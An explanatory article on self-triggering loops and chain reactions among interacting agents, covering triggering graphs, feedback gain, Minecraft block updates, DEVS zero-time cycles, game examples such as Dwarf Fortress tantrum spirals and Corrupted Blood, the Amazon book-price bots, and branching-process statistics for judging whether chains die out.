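# Self-triggering loops and chain reactions in multi-agent simulations

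## What a self-triggering loop is and how one forms

A self-triggering loop is a chain of triggers in which one action leads, directly or through other actions, to another action of the same kind. These loops occur wherever programs react to each other, such as in computer games, simulations of crowds and economies, trading systems, databases, and groups of assistants that run on large language models (LLMs, the text-generating models behind chatbots). Many are harmless and some are useful, but a loop with no effective stop can run until it exhausts a budget or pushes a price far from any sensible value.

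The participants are agents, which are programs or simulated characters that observe part of their surroundings and choose actions by their own rules or model. Agents can be very simple. In NetLogo, a programming language for simulations, the typical agent is a "turtle" that moves over a grid, and NetLogo's *Programming Guide* describes agents as "beings that can follow instructions". *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for organisations that deploy LLM agents, uses a more demanding definition of an agent as a system that plans, acts through tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Both kinds can get into loops, because a loop needs only enough intelligence to notice a change and respond to it.

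An agent-based simulation is a computer model in which many agents act on each other and on a shared environment in steps called ticks. *Time*, a University of Twente teaching page on NetLogo models, describes a tick as one pass through the same code, during which the agents sense their environment, decide and act. An event is a change that agents can react to, such as a message, a price change or a moved block. A trigger is the rule or disposition that makes an agent act when a certain kind of event occurs. In a game, a programmer usually writes the trigger down, while in an LLM agent it may just be a habit of answering politely.

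### Two agents that answer every message

Suppose a simulation has two agents, A and B, whose single rule is to answer every message they receive. A message sent in one tick arrives in the next. Nothing happens until the experimenter makes A send a greeting.

| Tick | What arrives | Which rule fires | What goes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | none (the experimenter starts A) | message 1, from A to B |
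| 1 | message 1, at B | B's | message 2, from B to A |
| 2 | message 2, at A | A's | message 3, from A to B |
| 3 | message 3, at B | B's | message 4, from B to A |

At the end of tick 2, the simulation is back where it was at the end of tick 0, with one message on its way from A to B. Only the message's number has changed, and neither rule depends on it. So ticks 3 and 4 must repeat ticks 1 and 2, and so must every later pair. By the end of tick 1,000, the agents have sent 1,001 messages. Neither program has a bug in the usual sense, since each has answered every message promptly, as its designer wanted.

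The loop rests on four conditions, and it ends if any one of them fails:

- An action changes something. A's reply puts a message in B's inbox.
- Another agent can observe the change. If B's mail filter hides everything from A, the message arrives and nothing follows.
- A rule makes that agent respond. If B answered only questions, A's greeting would be the end of the matter.
- The response changes something the first agent watches. If B wrote its answers into a private log, B would still respond to every message, but A would never see a reply.

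The fourth condition turns a reaction into a loop, and it is probably the easiest to overlook. Whoever writes B's rule knows what B will do, but has to check A's rule to see whether A reacts to the result.

### The triggering graph

A triggering graph is a diagram with one node per rule or action and an arrow wherever one can set off another. In the toy case, the graph has two nodes, "A answers" and "B answers", with an arrow in each direction. Following the arrows from either node leads back to it, and that closed path is the loop.

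Database researchers use these graphs for active databases, which run rules automatically when the data change. Lee and Ling (1999), in *Unrolling Cycle to Decide Trigger Termination*, give an example with two rules. One raises an employee's salary when the employee's allowance goes up, and the other raises the allowance of anyone in the accounts department whose salary goes up. If someone in accounts gets a pay rise, the two rules trigger each other forever. If the employee works in another department, the second rule's condition fails and nothing further happens. The graph is the same in both cases because its arrows show only which rules can trigger which others, not whether the rules' conditions are met.

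If the graph contains no closed path, every chain of rules must end, but a closed path doesn't prove that a chain can run forever. Lee and Ling illustrate this with a rule that inserts the pair (Y, 0) into a table whenever a pair (X, Y) enters it with X equal to 1. The rule can trigger itself, so the graph shows it as a node with an arrow back to itself. Starting from (1, 1), the rule inserts (1, 0), then (0, 0), and then stops because the first entry is no longer 1. No starting pair leads to the rule being triggered more than three times. No procedure can tell the finite cases from the endless ones for every possible set of rules.

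You can't always tell from the rules alone whether a loop will end, because that can also depend on the data. In another of their examples, a rise in an employee's salary triggers an equal rise for that employee's manager. This rule is also a node with an arrow to itself, but in an ordinary firm the rises pass from manager to manager and stop at the top. They would go on forever if the staff table listed the head of the firm as their own manager.

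### Routes by which the path closes

Reid and colleagues use "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another, whether a structured call to a program, a message in ordinary language or a file system that both agents read and write. A path of triggers can form a loop through any of these links, or within a single agent.

**Direct messages** carry the loop in the toy case. In a slightly more realistic version, a purchasing agent thanks suppliers for every confirmation, and a supplier's agent confirms receipt of every message. One order for paper clips then starts an endless exchange of thanks and confirmations.

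A loop can also form through **a shared environment**, where the agents send each other nothing and may hold no information about each other. Suppose one agent shortens any paragraph over 100 words in a shared document, while a second adds detail to any paragraph under 120 words. No paragraph length leaves both agents idle, so the text grows and shrinks for as long as they run. NetLogo supports this route directly. A turtle can read and change the variables of the patch of ground it stands on, so one turtle can leave a mark that another responds to later. This route may matter more than it seems to. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that few were deliberately connecting agents to each other, but that assistants working for different people could still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Because nobody designed those links, they are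 unlikely to appear on a diagram.

A single agent can form a loop by reacting to its own output. For example, an agent might summarise every new file in a folder and save each summary in the same folder. Each summary is a new file, so the agent summarises that too, and the process repeats. Once someone notices the loop, saving the summaries somewhere else fixes the problem.

**Retrying after a failure** can create a loop because each failure triggers another attempt. For example, an agent submits a form with a missing field, receives an error and resubmits the form unchanged, so every attempt fails for the same reason. The problem is worse when the retries help cause the failure. If fifty agents query a briefly overloaded server and each resends its query when it gets no answer, the extra queries can keep the server overloaded well after the original cause has gone.

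### Reinforcing and balancing feedback

A loop of triggers usually carries a quantity, such as a price, a queue length or a number of messages. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) defines a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its input, and notes that the cycle can amplify or dampen the system's behaviour. These two effects are usually called reinforcing feedback, where a change returns through the loop as a further push in the same direction, and balancing feedback, where it returns as a push the other way.

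Two automated sellers can form a reinforcing loop even when each follows a plausible pricing rule. Suppose one always sets its price 10% above its rival's, and the other always sets its price 5% below. Each trip round the loop multiplies the price by 1.10 × 0.95, or 1.045. This factor is the loop gain. The increase is only 4.5% per trip, but after 50 trips both prices are about nine times what they were.

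In a balancing loop, for example, an agent selling tickets raises the price when the queue gets longer, and the higher price makes buyers' agents leave, which shortens the queue. The system settles down if these responses are moderate, but if they are too strong or arrive late, the price overshoots and the queue swings between too long and too short. Even when the system settles, the agents may keep responding to each other indefinitely, with ever smaller price changes.

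Hammond and colleagues list feedback loops among what they call destabilising dynamics, along with chaos (extreme sensitivity to starting conditions) and phase transitions (abrupt shifts in a system's overall behaviour). They argue that looking for equilibria, the points where no agent has reason to change course, misses much of what can go wrong when agents keep reacting to each other. They treat the group as a dynamical system, a set of variables that change over time according to fixed equations. The variables are the state of the environment and the agents' actions, and also the agents' strategies if they learn. Agents that learn can change their rules as they experience the loop, so a triggering graph drawn before the run may be wrong by the middle of it.

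Hammond and colleagues' best-known case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes while automated traders reacted to the market and to each other. They acknowledge that later studies concluded the high-frequency trading algorithms did not cause the crash, though they contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. The case supports the claim that fast agents can make a fall worse, but it is weaker evidence that a loop among them started it. Whatever caused the crash, competition favours agents that act much faster than their human overseers, which leaves people little time to step in.

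A loop that is harmless in itself can also disrupt something that depends on the system settling. Hammond and colleagues make this point about cycles among learning agents. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so each bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to them. When automated bidders keep adjusting to one another, their bids can fail to settle at those values, and the auction no longer produces the honest bids it was designed to encourage.

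### Loops and their near relations

A chain reaction, or cascade, is a sequence of actions, each set off by an earlier one. It may or may not close into a loop. Suppose an agent passes a fire alarm to three colleagues, each of whom passes it to three more who have not heard it. The number of new alerts goes 3, 9, 27 and so on until everyone has heard, and then the alarm stops because no path leads back. A chain like this can be far larger than the endless reply loop between A and B and still end quickly. Its size depends on the branching ratio, the average number of further actions that one action directly sets off, which is separate from whether the chain closes into a loop.

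Loops also differ in what changes from one trip to the next. If A and B always send the same acknowledgement, the loop repeats exactly. If there is a third agent and each agent sends its answer to both of the others, one incoming message produces two outgoing ones, which produce four, and in the tenth tick the agents send 1,024. Growth can be less visible if two agents each quote the whole previous message in their reply, because the traffic stays at one message per tick while the messages get longer.

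Drift is harder to spot than either. If each agent paraphrases what it has just received, no two messages are the same and no count goes up, but after a few hundred exchanges the subject may have changed. Reid and colleagues call this kind of failure shared-understanding drift. As agents keep adapting to each other, their common vocabulary and conventions can gradually stop matching the facts, even though each agent reasons validly from the information it has. This can happen without an initial mistake or a decision by anyone. Hammond and colleagues mention a demonstration by Fort (2023) that put GPT-4(V), which interprets images, in a loop with DALL-E 3, which draws them. The outputs could be stable or unstable depending on the initial input.

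Programmers have long distinguished two ways processes can get stuck on each other. In a deadlock, each waits for the other, so neither acts. A and B would be in deadlock if each had the rule "speak only after the other has spoken". In a livelock, they keep responding to each other but make no progress. Oracle's Java tutorials compare this to two people who meet in a corridor and step aside to let each other pass, both to the same side, and then both back again. Unlike a deadlocked system, a livelocked one looks busy from outside, which may be why livelock can be mistaken for work. Repeated exchanges are livelock only if they are supposed to lead to progress. Two servers that signal each other every minute to confirm that both are running are not in livelock, even if they continue forever, because the exchange is their job.

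The corridor problem also depends on timing. If one person steps aside first and the other looks before moving, they can pass. NetLogo agents normally take turns, in a new random order each time a program uses a set of them, so a NetLogo simulation could run smoothly even if the same rules would cause livelock in a system where all agents move at once.

Finally, many loops are ordinary iteration. Debray and Hickey observe in *Constraint-Based Termination Analysis for Cyclic Active Database Rules* that rules which fire repeatedly until the database meets some condition arise naturally in many situations. An LLM agent is itself such a loop, since it plans, acts and observes until the task is done. For iteration to finish, each pass has to change something that a stopping condition tests, and the changes have to eventually meet that condition. The exchange between A and B can finish this way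 if every reply carries a number one lower than the message it answers and neither agent answers a zero. A greeting that carries the number ten then leads to exactly ten replies, even though the triggering graph still has the same two nodes and two arrows.

The loop between agents is separate from each agent's own loop. In the original toy case, A reads a message, answers it and stops, and B does the same. Both agents finish their task every time, but the exchange between them never ends, and no part of either program is written to end it.

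### The sense in which loops are emergent

Hammond and colleagues call a behaviour emergent when a whole made of interacting parts exhibits it but none of the parts does so individually, and they distinguish this from mere accumulation. The reply loop fits this definition. When A or B is tested alone with one message, it sends one reply and falls silent, so a thousand such tests of each agent would not reveal the loop. Reid and colleagues conclude that some failures cannot be broken down into failures of individual agents, so organisations that run agents need governance that covers the system they form together.

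Anyone who compares the two rules can quickly predict this kind of emergence. Often nobody does, because different people wrote the rules or because one of the agents was added later as part of someone else's product. The agents themselves are badly placed to notice the loop. *The Agent-Based Model and Simulation of Sexual Selection and Pair Formation Mechanisms* adopts a definition by Ferber under which an agent observes its environment only locally and has only partial knowledge of it. With such a limited view, A can't detect the loop and treats each message as just another one to answer.

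The agent that summarises its own summaries is a borderline case because it has no partner. Hammond and colleagues accept that a single simple agent can get stuck in a loop under certain environmental conditions, but see more opportunities for instability with several adaptive agents. Even with one agent, the loop requires both the rule and the folder where the agent saves its output, so a test that happened to save the output elsewhere would pass.

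It is hard to say whether the salary rule or the allowance rule is at fault, because each is reasonable without the other. Removing either one ends the loop, and so would capping the total rise. The choice between these repairs depends on how the firm wants to pay its accountants, which can't be determined from the triggering graph.

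## Chain reactions in games and simulation engines

The reply loop between A and B settled into one message per tick only because each message took a tick to arrive. With instant delivery, the same two rules would produce messages endlessly in tick 0, and tick 1 would never begin. How a chain reaction unfolds therefore depends partly on the engine, the part of a game or simulation that runs the clock and picks which rule to run next. Games provide unusually good evidence about this because players deliberately test an engine's limits and file detailed bug reports.

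### Block updates in Minecraft

Minecraft, a building game set in a world of cubic blocks, normally runs at 20 ticks per second, according to wiki.ronlab.site's *Tick*, a copy of a Minecraft Wiki page. The computer therefore has 50 milliseconds to process each tick. If a tick takes longer, the game slows down, because it times nearly everything in ticks.

When a block changes, the game sends its neighbours a block update, which prompts them to check whether they need to respond, according to wiki.ronlab.site's *Block update*. A torch falls off if its supporting block has gone, and a fence changes shape to join a new fence beside it. Any neighbour that changes can prompt its own neighbours, so breaking one block can start a long chain reaction.

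Suppose a change in block A triggers B and then C, and B's reaction triggers D and E. Minecraft works depth-first, following each branch to its end before starting the next, so the blocks react in the order B, D, E, C. A breadth-first engine would process all of A's neighbours before moving outward, in the order B, C, D, E. If D's reaction removes C, then C reacts only in the breadth-first engine, even though the blocks follow the same rules in both.

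Until 2022, the game ordered its updates by recursion. The code that updated A called the code that updated B, which called the code that updated D, and no call could finish until the calls it had made were finished. The computer records each unfinished call in a reserved area of memory called the stack. A long enough chain filled the stack, and the program failed with a stack overflow. Even a chain that didn't loop, such as a long row of powered rails, could cause this.

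Players turned this failure into a tool called update suppression. They built a line of rails that overflowed the stack whenever an update reached it, which made the game abandon the updates still waiting. A block of sand could then stay in mid-air after someone broke the stone beneath it. The trick became riskier in late 2021. According to *Stack overflow caused by player action no longer handled gracefully*, a report on Mojira, the game's bug tracker, the server used to survive an overflow caused by a player's action, but the same overflow stopped it after the game switched to Java 17, a newer version of its programming language. The reporter added that this also happened in normal play when one action set off many updates.

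The fix came in March 2022 with 22w11a, the first test version of Minecraft 1.19. Tisawesomeness noted in *Minecraft 22w11a* that the game now processed updates iteratively and would no longer overflow. In an iterative design, the code keeps a list of pending updates. It takes one, runs it, adds any new updates to the list and repeats. No call has to stay unfinished while others run, and the list is stored in general memory, which has room for far more entries.

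WyvernElement, in *"Update suppression" no longer works*, described the change as a switch from a stack to a queue, and complained that players had lost many unusual blocks that only suppression could create. The tracker lists the complaint as "Works As Intended". The order still seems to be depth-first, although "queue" suggests first come, first served, which would make it breadth-first. In the comments under the report on Mojira, one user points out that the order hasn't changed and that the stack has just moved to general memory. The game's code may have added to the confusion, since mappings.dev's *History*, which lists the names different projects use for parts of the code, has both "stack" and "queue" for the same list.

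The same user also explains that the game now collects all the updates that one update causes before running any of them. This lets a block finish its own change before its neighbours react, while under recursion they could react partway through. Another commenter welcomed the end of recursion because an overflow at the wrong moment, such as while the game was loading part of the map, could corrupt the world.

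The overflow had accidentally limited chains of block updates by ending any that went on too long. Without it, an endless chain could keep a tick from ever finishing. Mojang, the game's developer, added a replacement limit in version 1.19, a server setting called max-chained-neighbor-updates. It sets how many neighbour updates can follow one another before the game skips the rest. The default is 1,000,000, according to a sample settings file on wiki.ronlab.site, and a negative value removes the limit. Skipping updates keeps the server running, but a skipped block never checks its surroundings, so in principle sand could still be left hanging in the air.

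### Updates scheduled for a later tick

Some Minecraft reactions are delayed. Flowing water and several components of redstone, the game's version of electrical wiring, schedule an update for a particular future tick. A redstone repeater passes a signal on after 2, 4, 6 or 8 ticks. Players build clocks, which are deliberate self-triggering loops, by joining repeaters into rings. A pulse travelling round four repeaters with a delay of 2 ticks each returns to its starting point every 8 ticks, or two and a half times a second, and can keep circulating for as long as the game runs.

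Java Edition, the main PC version, runs at most 65,536 of these scheduled updates in one tick and leaves the rest for the next. In *Only 65536 scheduled updates can be performed per tick*, Marcono1234 called the limit seemingly arbitrary and warned that it could break machines that rely on an update having already happened. Marcono1234 demonstrated the problem with a world in which one button activates 65,540 command blocks, which run typed commands. The message "One tick later" then appears in the chat four times, once for each update over the limit.

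The demonstration proves that the delay exists, but it is weaker evidence of harm. The report gives no example of the cap breaking a machine that someone had built for another purpose. Marcono1234 observes that so many updates freeze the server for several minutes anyway, and argues that the cap therefore does little for performance. The freeze also means that few players are likely to run a machine that big. The copy of the report in Mojang's old tracker has seven votes, a low priority and no resolution.

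The complaint is stronger for Bedrock Edition, the version for phones and consoles, because a dense but sensible machine could reach its limit of only 100 per tick in each chunk (a 16-by-16 column of the map). mjo114514 found in *Only 100 of certain redstone components can be processed simultaneously* that when more than 100 observers (blocks that detect changes beside them) flash at once in a chunk, the extra ones lag behind. A commenter replied that the cap is probably deliberate, because overload could crash the game or corrupt the map.

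The caps on scheduled updates only postpone work, so a loop that reaches them keeps running, but more slowly, and it may fall out of sync with the rest of its machine. When a chain reaches the max-chained-neighbor-updates limit, however, the game discards the remaining updates, which ends the chain, at least along the skipped branches.

Even when no cap is involved, whether a clock keeps running can depend on which way it faces. According to *Block update*, a block usually prompts its west and east neighbours first, so turning a machine by 90 degrees changes which of its parts react first. In *0-tick clock is still directional with Redstone Experiments enabled*, Joniprog built the same very fast piston clock in two directions. One ran continuously and the other stopped after a second.

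In 2024, Mojang experimented with making redstone wire less dependent on direction. The experimental wire updated the parts nearest the power source first and settled ties with a single random choice for the whole line. Mojang reasoned that fewer possible orders would make the results more predictable. The next test version dropped most of the randomness and always went left first, according to wiki.ronlab.site's *Redstone Experiments*. The experiment changed only the wire, and other parts kept their old ordering.

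Players notice even small changes like this. The 2022 rewrite reversed the order in which powered rails updated. Mojang's *Powered rail / activator rail update order is reversed* lists the bug as fixed in the next test version.

### Loops that take no simulated time

All of Minecraft's neighbour updates happen within a tick, so a loop made only of them uses no game time. The same problem arises in discrete-event simulation, where the engine jumps from one event to the next instead of stepping through ticks. Bernard Zeigler's DEVS (Discrete Event System Specification), a mathematical framework for such models, includes an exact condition for when the clock can get stuck.

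*An Introduction to Classic DEVS* (Van Tendeloo and Vangheluwe, 2017) explains the framework with a traffic light. The light is always in one state, such as green. The time advance function, ta, gives how long the light will stay in that state unless interrupted. When the time runs out, the light sends any output and moves to its next state. An outside input, such as a police officer's order to switch to manual control, can change its state early.

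DEVS allows a time advance of zero. Van Tendeloo and Vangheluwe explain that a modeller may use one because the real delay is too short to matter or because the state exists only for convenience. Their traffic light has a "going manual" state of the second kind. A DEVS component can send output only when it leaves a state on its own, so an officer's order first puts the light into this artificial state, which lasts no time. As the light leaves it, the light sends a message that it is turning off. It then stays in manual mode until another order comes, so the zero-time step is harmless.

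A simulation can get stuck when zero-time steps form a cycle. *Emergence at the Fundamental Systems Level* (Zeigler and Muzy, 2016) describes a system in which four states form a cycle and every transition takes zero time. Once the system enters this cycle, the computer keeps processing state changes forever, but simulated time never advances, so the system's state one second later is undefined.

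A DEVS model is legitimate if this can't happen. For every endless sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on that the model can pass through, the total

ta(s₀) + ta(s₁) + ta(s₂) + …

must grow without limit. The zero-time cycle fails because its total never rises. It isn't enough for every delay to be above zero, either. If the first trip round a loop takes one second, the next half a second, the next a quarter and so on, the total approaches two seconds and never passes it, however many trips the loop makes. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008) describes both cases as Zeno behaviour, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes concerned infinitely many steps in a finite time.

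A minimum delay solves both problems. If every trip round a loop takes at least d units of simulated time, the loop can complete at most T/d trips in any period of length T. The delay needn't apply to every step. If A and B both answer instantly, delaying messages from B to A by one tick is enough, because each round trip then takes at least a tick. Zeigler and Muzy treat the connections between components as instantaneous and suggest representing any real delay with a separate delay component. A modeller can put one between B and A without changing either agent's rule.

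With the delay, A and B still answer each other forever, one round per tick, but other agents can act between rounds and the simulation can reach a planned end at tick 1,000. The delay doesn't prevent growth. In the earlier example, where three agents each forward every answer to both of the others, the number of messages doubles every tick. By tick 30, a single tick contains more than a billion messages, so the model is valid in theory but the computer can no longer make practical progress.

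*Constraint-Driven Modeling Enabling Dual Model Checking and Simulation for Discrete Event Systems* (2026) uses a related technique, rounding times to a grid, to keep the number of possible transitions finite so that software can check all of them. The modeller chooses a time resolution, and the model postpones any input that falls between two grid points to the later one. With a resolution of 0.1 seconds, an input at 3.14 seconds takes effect at 3.2. This rules out inputs at ever-shorter intervals. But an input already on a grid point isn't postponed, so rounding alone wouldn't break a loop whose steps take no time.

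Adding a delay is easy when someone knows where the zero-time cycle is, but it can be impossible to find out whether a model has one. Zeigler and Muzy recall an earlier proof that no procedure can decide for every DEVS model whether it is legitimate. The proof represents a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, as a DEVS model that takes zero time for every step and waits forever once it halts. The model is legitimate exactly when the machine halts, and no general method can predict whether a Turing machine will halt.

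Zeigler and Muzy also ran randomly generated Turing machines to see how often the question is hard to answer in practice. About a third halted, mostly within 16 steps, and the rest appeared never to halt. For machines like these, a short trial run settles nearly every case. But the machines had only two symbols and three states, so this is weak evidence about a game with thousands of interacting rules.

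### Loops in Magic: The Gathering

In the card game Magic: The Gathering, many cards have triggers, and nothing else in the game advances while a chain of mandatory triggers runs. A loop of mandatory triggers would leave the players stuck, much as a zero-time cycle leaves a simulation stuck.

Three copies of the card Oblivion Ring can do this. When an Oblivion Ring enters play, it removes another card that isn't a land. When it leaves play, the card it removed comes back. Suppose Ring 2 has removed Ring 1, and the only other cards in play are lands. A player now plays Ring 3:

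- Ring 3 has to remove Ring 2, which brings back Ring 1.
- Ring 1 has to remove Ring 3, which brings back Ring 2.
- Ring 2 has to remove Ring 1, which brings back Ring 3, and the sequence starts again.

Some loops continue without any player choosing to continue them. For these, Magic Judges' *MTR 4.4 Loops*, a section of the tournament rules, requires each player in turn to say how many repetitions they will allow before using a card to break the loop, or that they will take no action. If nobody acts, the game is a draw. Otherwise, the game moves forward by the lowest number of repetitions named, and the player who named it must break the loop.

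A different procedure applies when one player chooses to keep the loop going. Suppose two cards together let their owner gain one life point as often as they like. The owner must name a finite number of repetitions, such as a million. The opponent either accepts or names a lower number after which they intend to intervene. The players then skip to the result. This shortcut works because every repetition is identical, so everyone can calculate the state of the game after any number of them. If two players are both sustaining a loop within a turn, each names a number and the lower one applies.

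Players can't skip ahead in a loop that depends on chance. For example, a player might want to keep shuffling their deck until the cards come out in a useful order. That would probably happen eventually, but no particular number of shuffles guarantees it, so there is no definite result to skip to. The player has to perform the actions one at a time, and must stop if the game reaches a state that is the same as an earlier one in every way that matters.

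To keep players from getting around these rules, the tournament rules prohibit making irrelevant changes between repetitions to disguise a loop, and they count proposing loops to run down the clock as stalling. A judge decides what counts as a loop. This is probably unavoidable, because the game's cards can simulate any computer program. Software engines rarely have a judge. Minecraft's limit counts updates without checking whether they repeat, so it can cut off a long useful chain as well as an endless one.

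### The tantrum spiral in Dwarf Fortress

Dwarf Fortress simulates a settlement of dwarves who have friends, lovers, personalities and moods. Its best-known chain reaction is the tantrum spiral, in which an unhappy dwarf does something violent, the violence makes other dwarves unhappy, and some of them become violent too. The figures below come from Dwarf Fortress Wiki's *v0.34:Tantrum* and describe version 0.34, from 2012. Releases from 2014 onward replaced the single happiness score with emotions and accumulated stress. Dwarves can still throw tantrums, but the odds below no longer apply.

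In version 0.34 of Dwarf Fortress, only a dwarf in the lowest mood, "Miserable", could throw a tantrum. Each frame, such a dwarf had a 1 in 1,000 chance of responding to its misery, or about 70% per in-game day. Each response raised a hidden mental instability score, which was the percentage chance that the dwarf would go insane. If the dwarf stayed sane, its anger trait determined how likely it was to throw a tantrum. During a tantrum, dwarves could start fist fights, throw things and destroy buildings. They would be punished for it, and if the punishment killed them, their friends would grieve.

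The wiki illustrates the spiral with an invented fortress of ten dwarves. Asob, a craftsdwarf, feels an urge to build something but can't find the bones or shells it requires. Asob goes berserk, kills Bëmbul and wounds Cilob before another dwarf, Ilral, strikes Asob down. Bëmbul's lover, Dodók, then throws a tantrum and kills Cilob. Cilob is the second friend Fikod has lost, so Fikod throws a tantrum as well and smashes two beds, one of them Edëm's. Edëm, who has also lost two friends and now has nowhere to sleep, jumps into the only well and dies.

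The damage now spreads through the environment as well as through grief. The body contaminates the water, so Geshud, who is in hospital after a punch from Litast, dies of thirst, and Kikrost dies of an infected cut that nobody could wash. In another tantrum, Dodók destroys a bridge, which drowns Fikod. Dodók later jumps into magma, and that death sends Ilral berserk. By the end, nine dwarves are dead and the tenth is unlikely to survive long.

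According to the wiki, this takes many friendships and a lot of bad luck, and the story is meant to entertain. Still, it shows why the spiral is hard to stop by fixing one problem. Burying the dead quickly reduces grief but doesn't provide clean water, and a new well doesn't improve Ilral's mood. The friendships that keep dwarves happy in quiet times also spread grief among them.

The random delay gives the player some time to act. A miserable dwarf has a 1 in 1,000 chance of responding each frame, so a response takes 1,000 frames on average, or most of an in-game day. The wiki suggests using that time to lock the unhappiest dwarves into comfortable rooms of their own, where they can break the furniture without hurting anyone. If nobody intervenes, the spiral may end because moods recover or because too few dwarves are left to continue it.

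### Corrupted Blood in World of Warcraft

A September 2005 outbreak in the online game World of Warcraft lacked that last limit. Blizzard, the game's developer, had added a dungeon whose final monster, Hakkar, could infect players with a spell called Corrupted Blood. The spell drained their health for a few seconds and spread to anyone nearby. Strong characters could survive it, but weak ones died almost at once. Blizzard meant the infection to stay inside the dungeon, where players would lose it once they survived it or died.

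The infection escaped through pets, the animals or demons that some players fight alongside and can dismiss and summon again later. Dismissing an infected pet paused its infection, so when its owner summoned the pet in a crowded city, the infection was still active and began to spread.

Two features of the game kept the outbreak going. Computer-run characters, such as shopkeepers and guards, could catch the infection and pass it on but usually didn't die of it, so they kept infecting players who came near. Death in World of Warcraft is also temporary, unlike in Dwarf Fortress, where a dead dwarf can't throw another tantrum. Players who died of Corrupted Blood could return to life, walk back into the same city and catch it again, so the outbreak had potential victims as long as people kept logging in.

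Many players fled the cities, and others spread the infection deliberately. Blizzard tried to quarantine affected areas, but players didn't comply. The outbreak ended only after Blizzard reset servers and changed the game so that pets could no longer catch Corrupted Blood and carry it out of the dungeon.

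## When a chain reaction dies out and when it grows

In April 2011, two Amazon sellers were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, while used copies started at $35.54. A member of the biologist Michael Eisen's lab found these prices when trying to buy a spare copy, as Eisen describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Eisen kept checking the page and worked out the two rules behind the prices. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Several hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

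The loop gain was therefore 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, which doubles a price roughly every three rounds. On the second day, bordeebook's price reached $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at this gain would bring it to $23.7 million, and it peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97. Eisen concludes that somebody had noticed. *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (Gregory, 2011) dates Eisen's blog post to 22 April, three days after the drop.

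Nobody knows when the loop began. If it started from an ordinary price like $134.97, it would have taken about 51 daily rounds, or seven weeks, to reach the peak.

After k rounds, a loop with gain g has multiplied the price by gᵏ. The price shrinks towards zero if g is below 1 and grows without limit if g is above 1. Whether the price rises or falls depends only on the product of the two sellers' factors, so profnath's program could undercut its rival every day and still help push the price up. If bordeebook had charged only 0.1% more than profnath, the gain would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have slowly fallen. Bordeebook's large markup may have been sensible, since Eisen suspects that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy a copy elsewhere if anyone ordered one.

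### Chains that branch

Each price change on Amazon drew exactly one response. Agents are often less regular, and may ignore one message but send three replies to the next. The standard model for this behavior is the branching process, in which each action triggers a random number of further actions, independently of the others. The average number of actions triggered by each action is the branching ratio, m.

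One action leads to m further actions on average, those lead to m², and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total, including the first action, is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m).

In *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, Russo (2026) calculates 2 actions at a ratio of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. When the ratio is near 1, a small increase adds many more actions.

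Most chains are nowhere near the average size. Suppose the number of further actions follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events. The variance of the total is then m/(1 − m)³, which gives these figures:

| Branching ratio | Average total | Standard deviation | Chains that end with the first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% |
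| 0.99 | 100 | 995 | 37% |

*Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of high-speed trading data, gives the Borel distribution as the exact distribution of chain sizes. Under this distribution, a chain has s actions with probability e^(−ms)(ms)^(s−1)/s!. At a ratio of m = 0.9, about 1.7% of chains exceed 100 actions, so one very long chain doesn't prove that the ratio is above 1.

In the reply loop between A and B, every message gets exactly one reply, so the ratio is 1 and the loop never ends. But if the number of replies varies and still averages 1, every chain eventually dies out, although the expected total number of messages is infinite. If the network loses one message in a hundred, the ratio for A and B falls to 0.99 and the exchange lasts 100 messages on average.

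At a ratio of 1, chains have no typical size. The probability of a chain of size S falls roughly as S^(−3/2) when S is large. *Emergent Macro-Criticality from Micro-Critical Agents* (2026) compared chain sizes in an agent simulation with this pattern while varying how far the agents could see and how strongly their internal parts were connected. Some settings produced almost no activity and others saturated the group. In a band between these extremes, chain sizes came close to the pattern. A close match suggests a ratio near 1, but other mechanisms can also produce a wide spread of sizes.

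### Why a few quiet tests prove little

Above a ratio of 1, the average chain grows without limit, but many individual chains still die by chance. Let s be the probability that a chain survives indefinitely. A chain dies only if every chain started by its first action's offspring also dies. With Poisson offspring, this leads to the equation

s = 1 − e^(−ms).

At a ratio of 1.5, about 58% of chains survive. At 1.1, only about 18% do.

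Suppose a team tests a group of agents by triggering one action, and the chain dies out in all five tests. If the ratio is 1.5, the probability of this is about 1.3%. If the ratio is 1.1, the probability is 38%, and the team would need 16 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one chain grow. If the team then deployed the agents at that ratio and the same action occurred 1,000 times on the first day, about 176 of those actions would start a growing chain.

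The sizes of the chains that die out don't help much in judging whether the ratio is above 1. At a ratio of 1.5, these chains average only 2.7 actions, and their sizes follow exactly the distribution that a ratio of 0.63 would produce. Likewise, the chains that die out at 1.1 look like chains from a system with a ratio of 0.91. A team that ran a handful of tests and measured only chains that ended could wrongly conclude that the ratio was safely below 1.

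In a small group, the chance of a large chain reaction rises gradually with the ratio, without a sharp change at 1. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) simulated a false claim spreading among 32 agents, with 500 runs for each setting. They counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents asserted the claim or passed it on as true. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs at a ratio of 0.64, 19.6% at 1.2 and 58.4% at 2.4.

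### Agents that trigger each other

A single ratio isn't enough when different agents respond differently. Suppose each action by agent A triggers 0.5 actions by B on average, and each action by B triggers 3 by A. Neither agent triggers itself. A matrix can hold these averages:

| | Triggered by one A action | Triggered by one B action |
|---|---|---|
| **A actions** | 0 | 3 |
| **B actions** | 0.5 | 0 |

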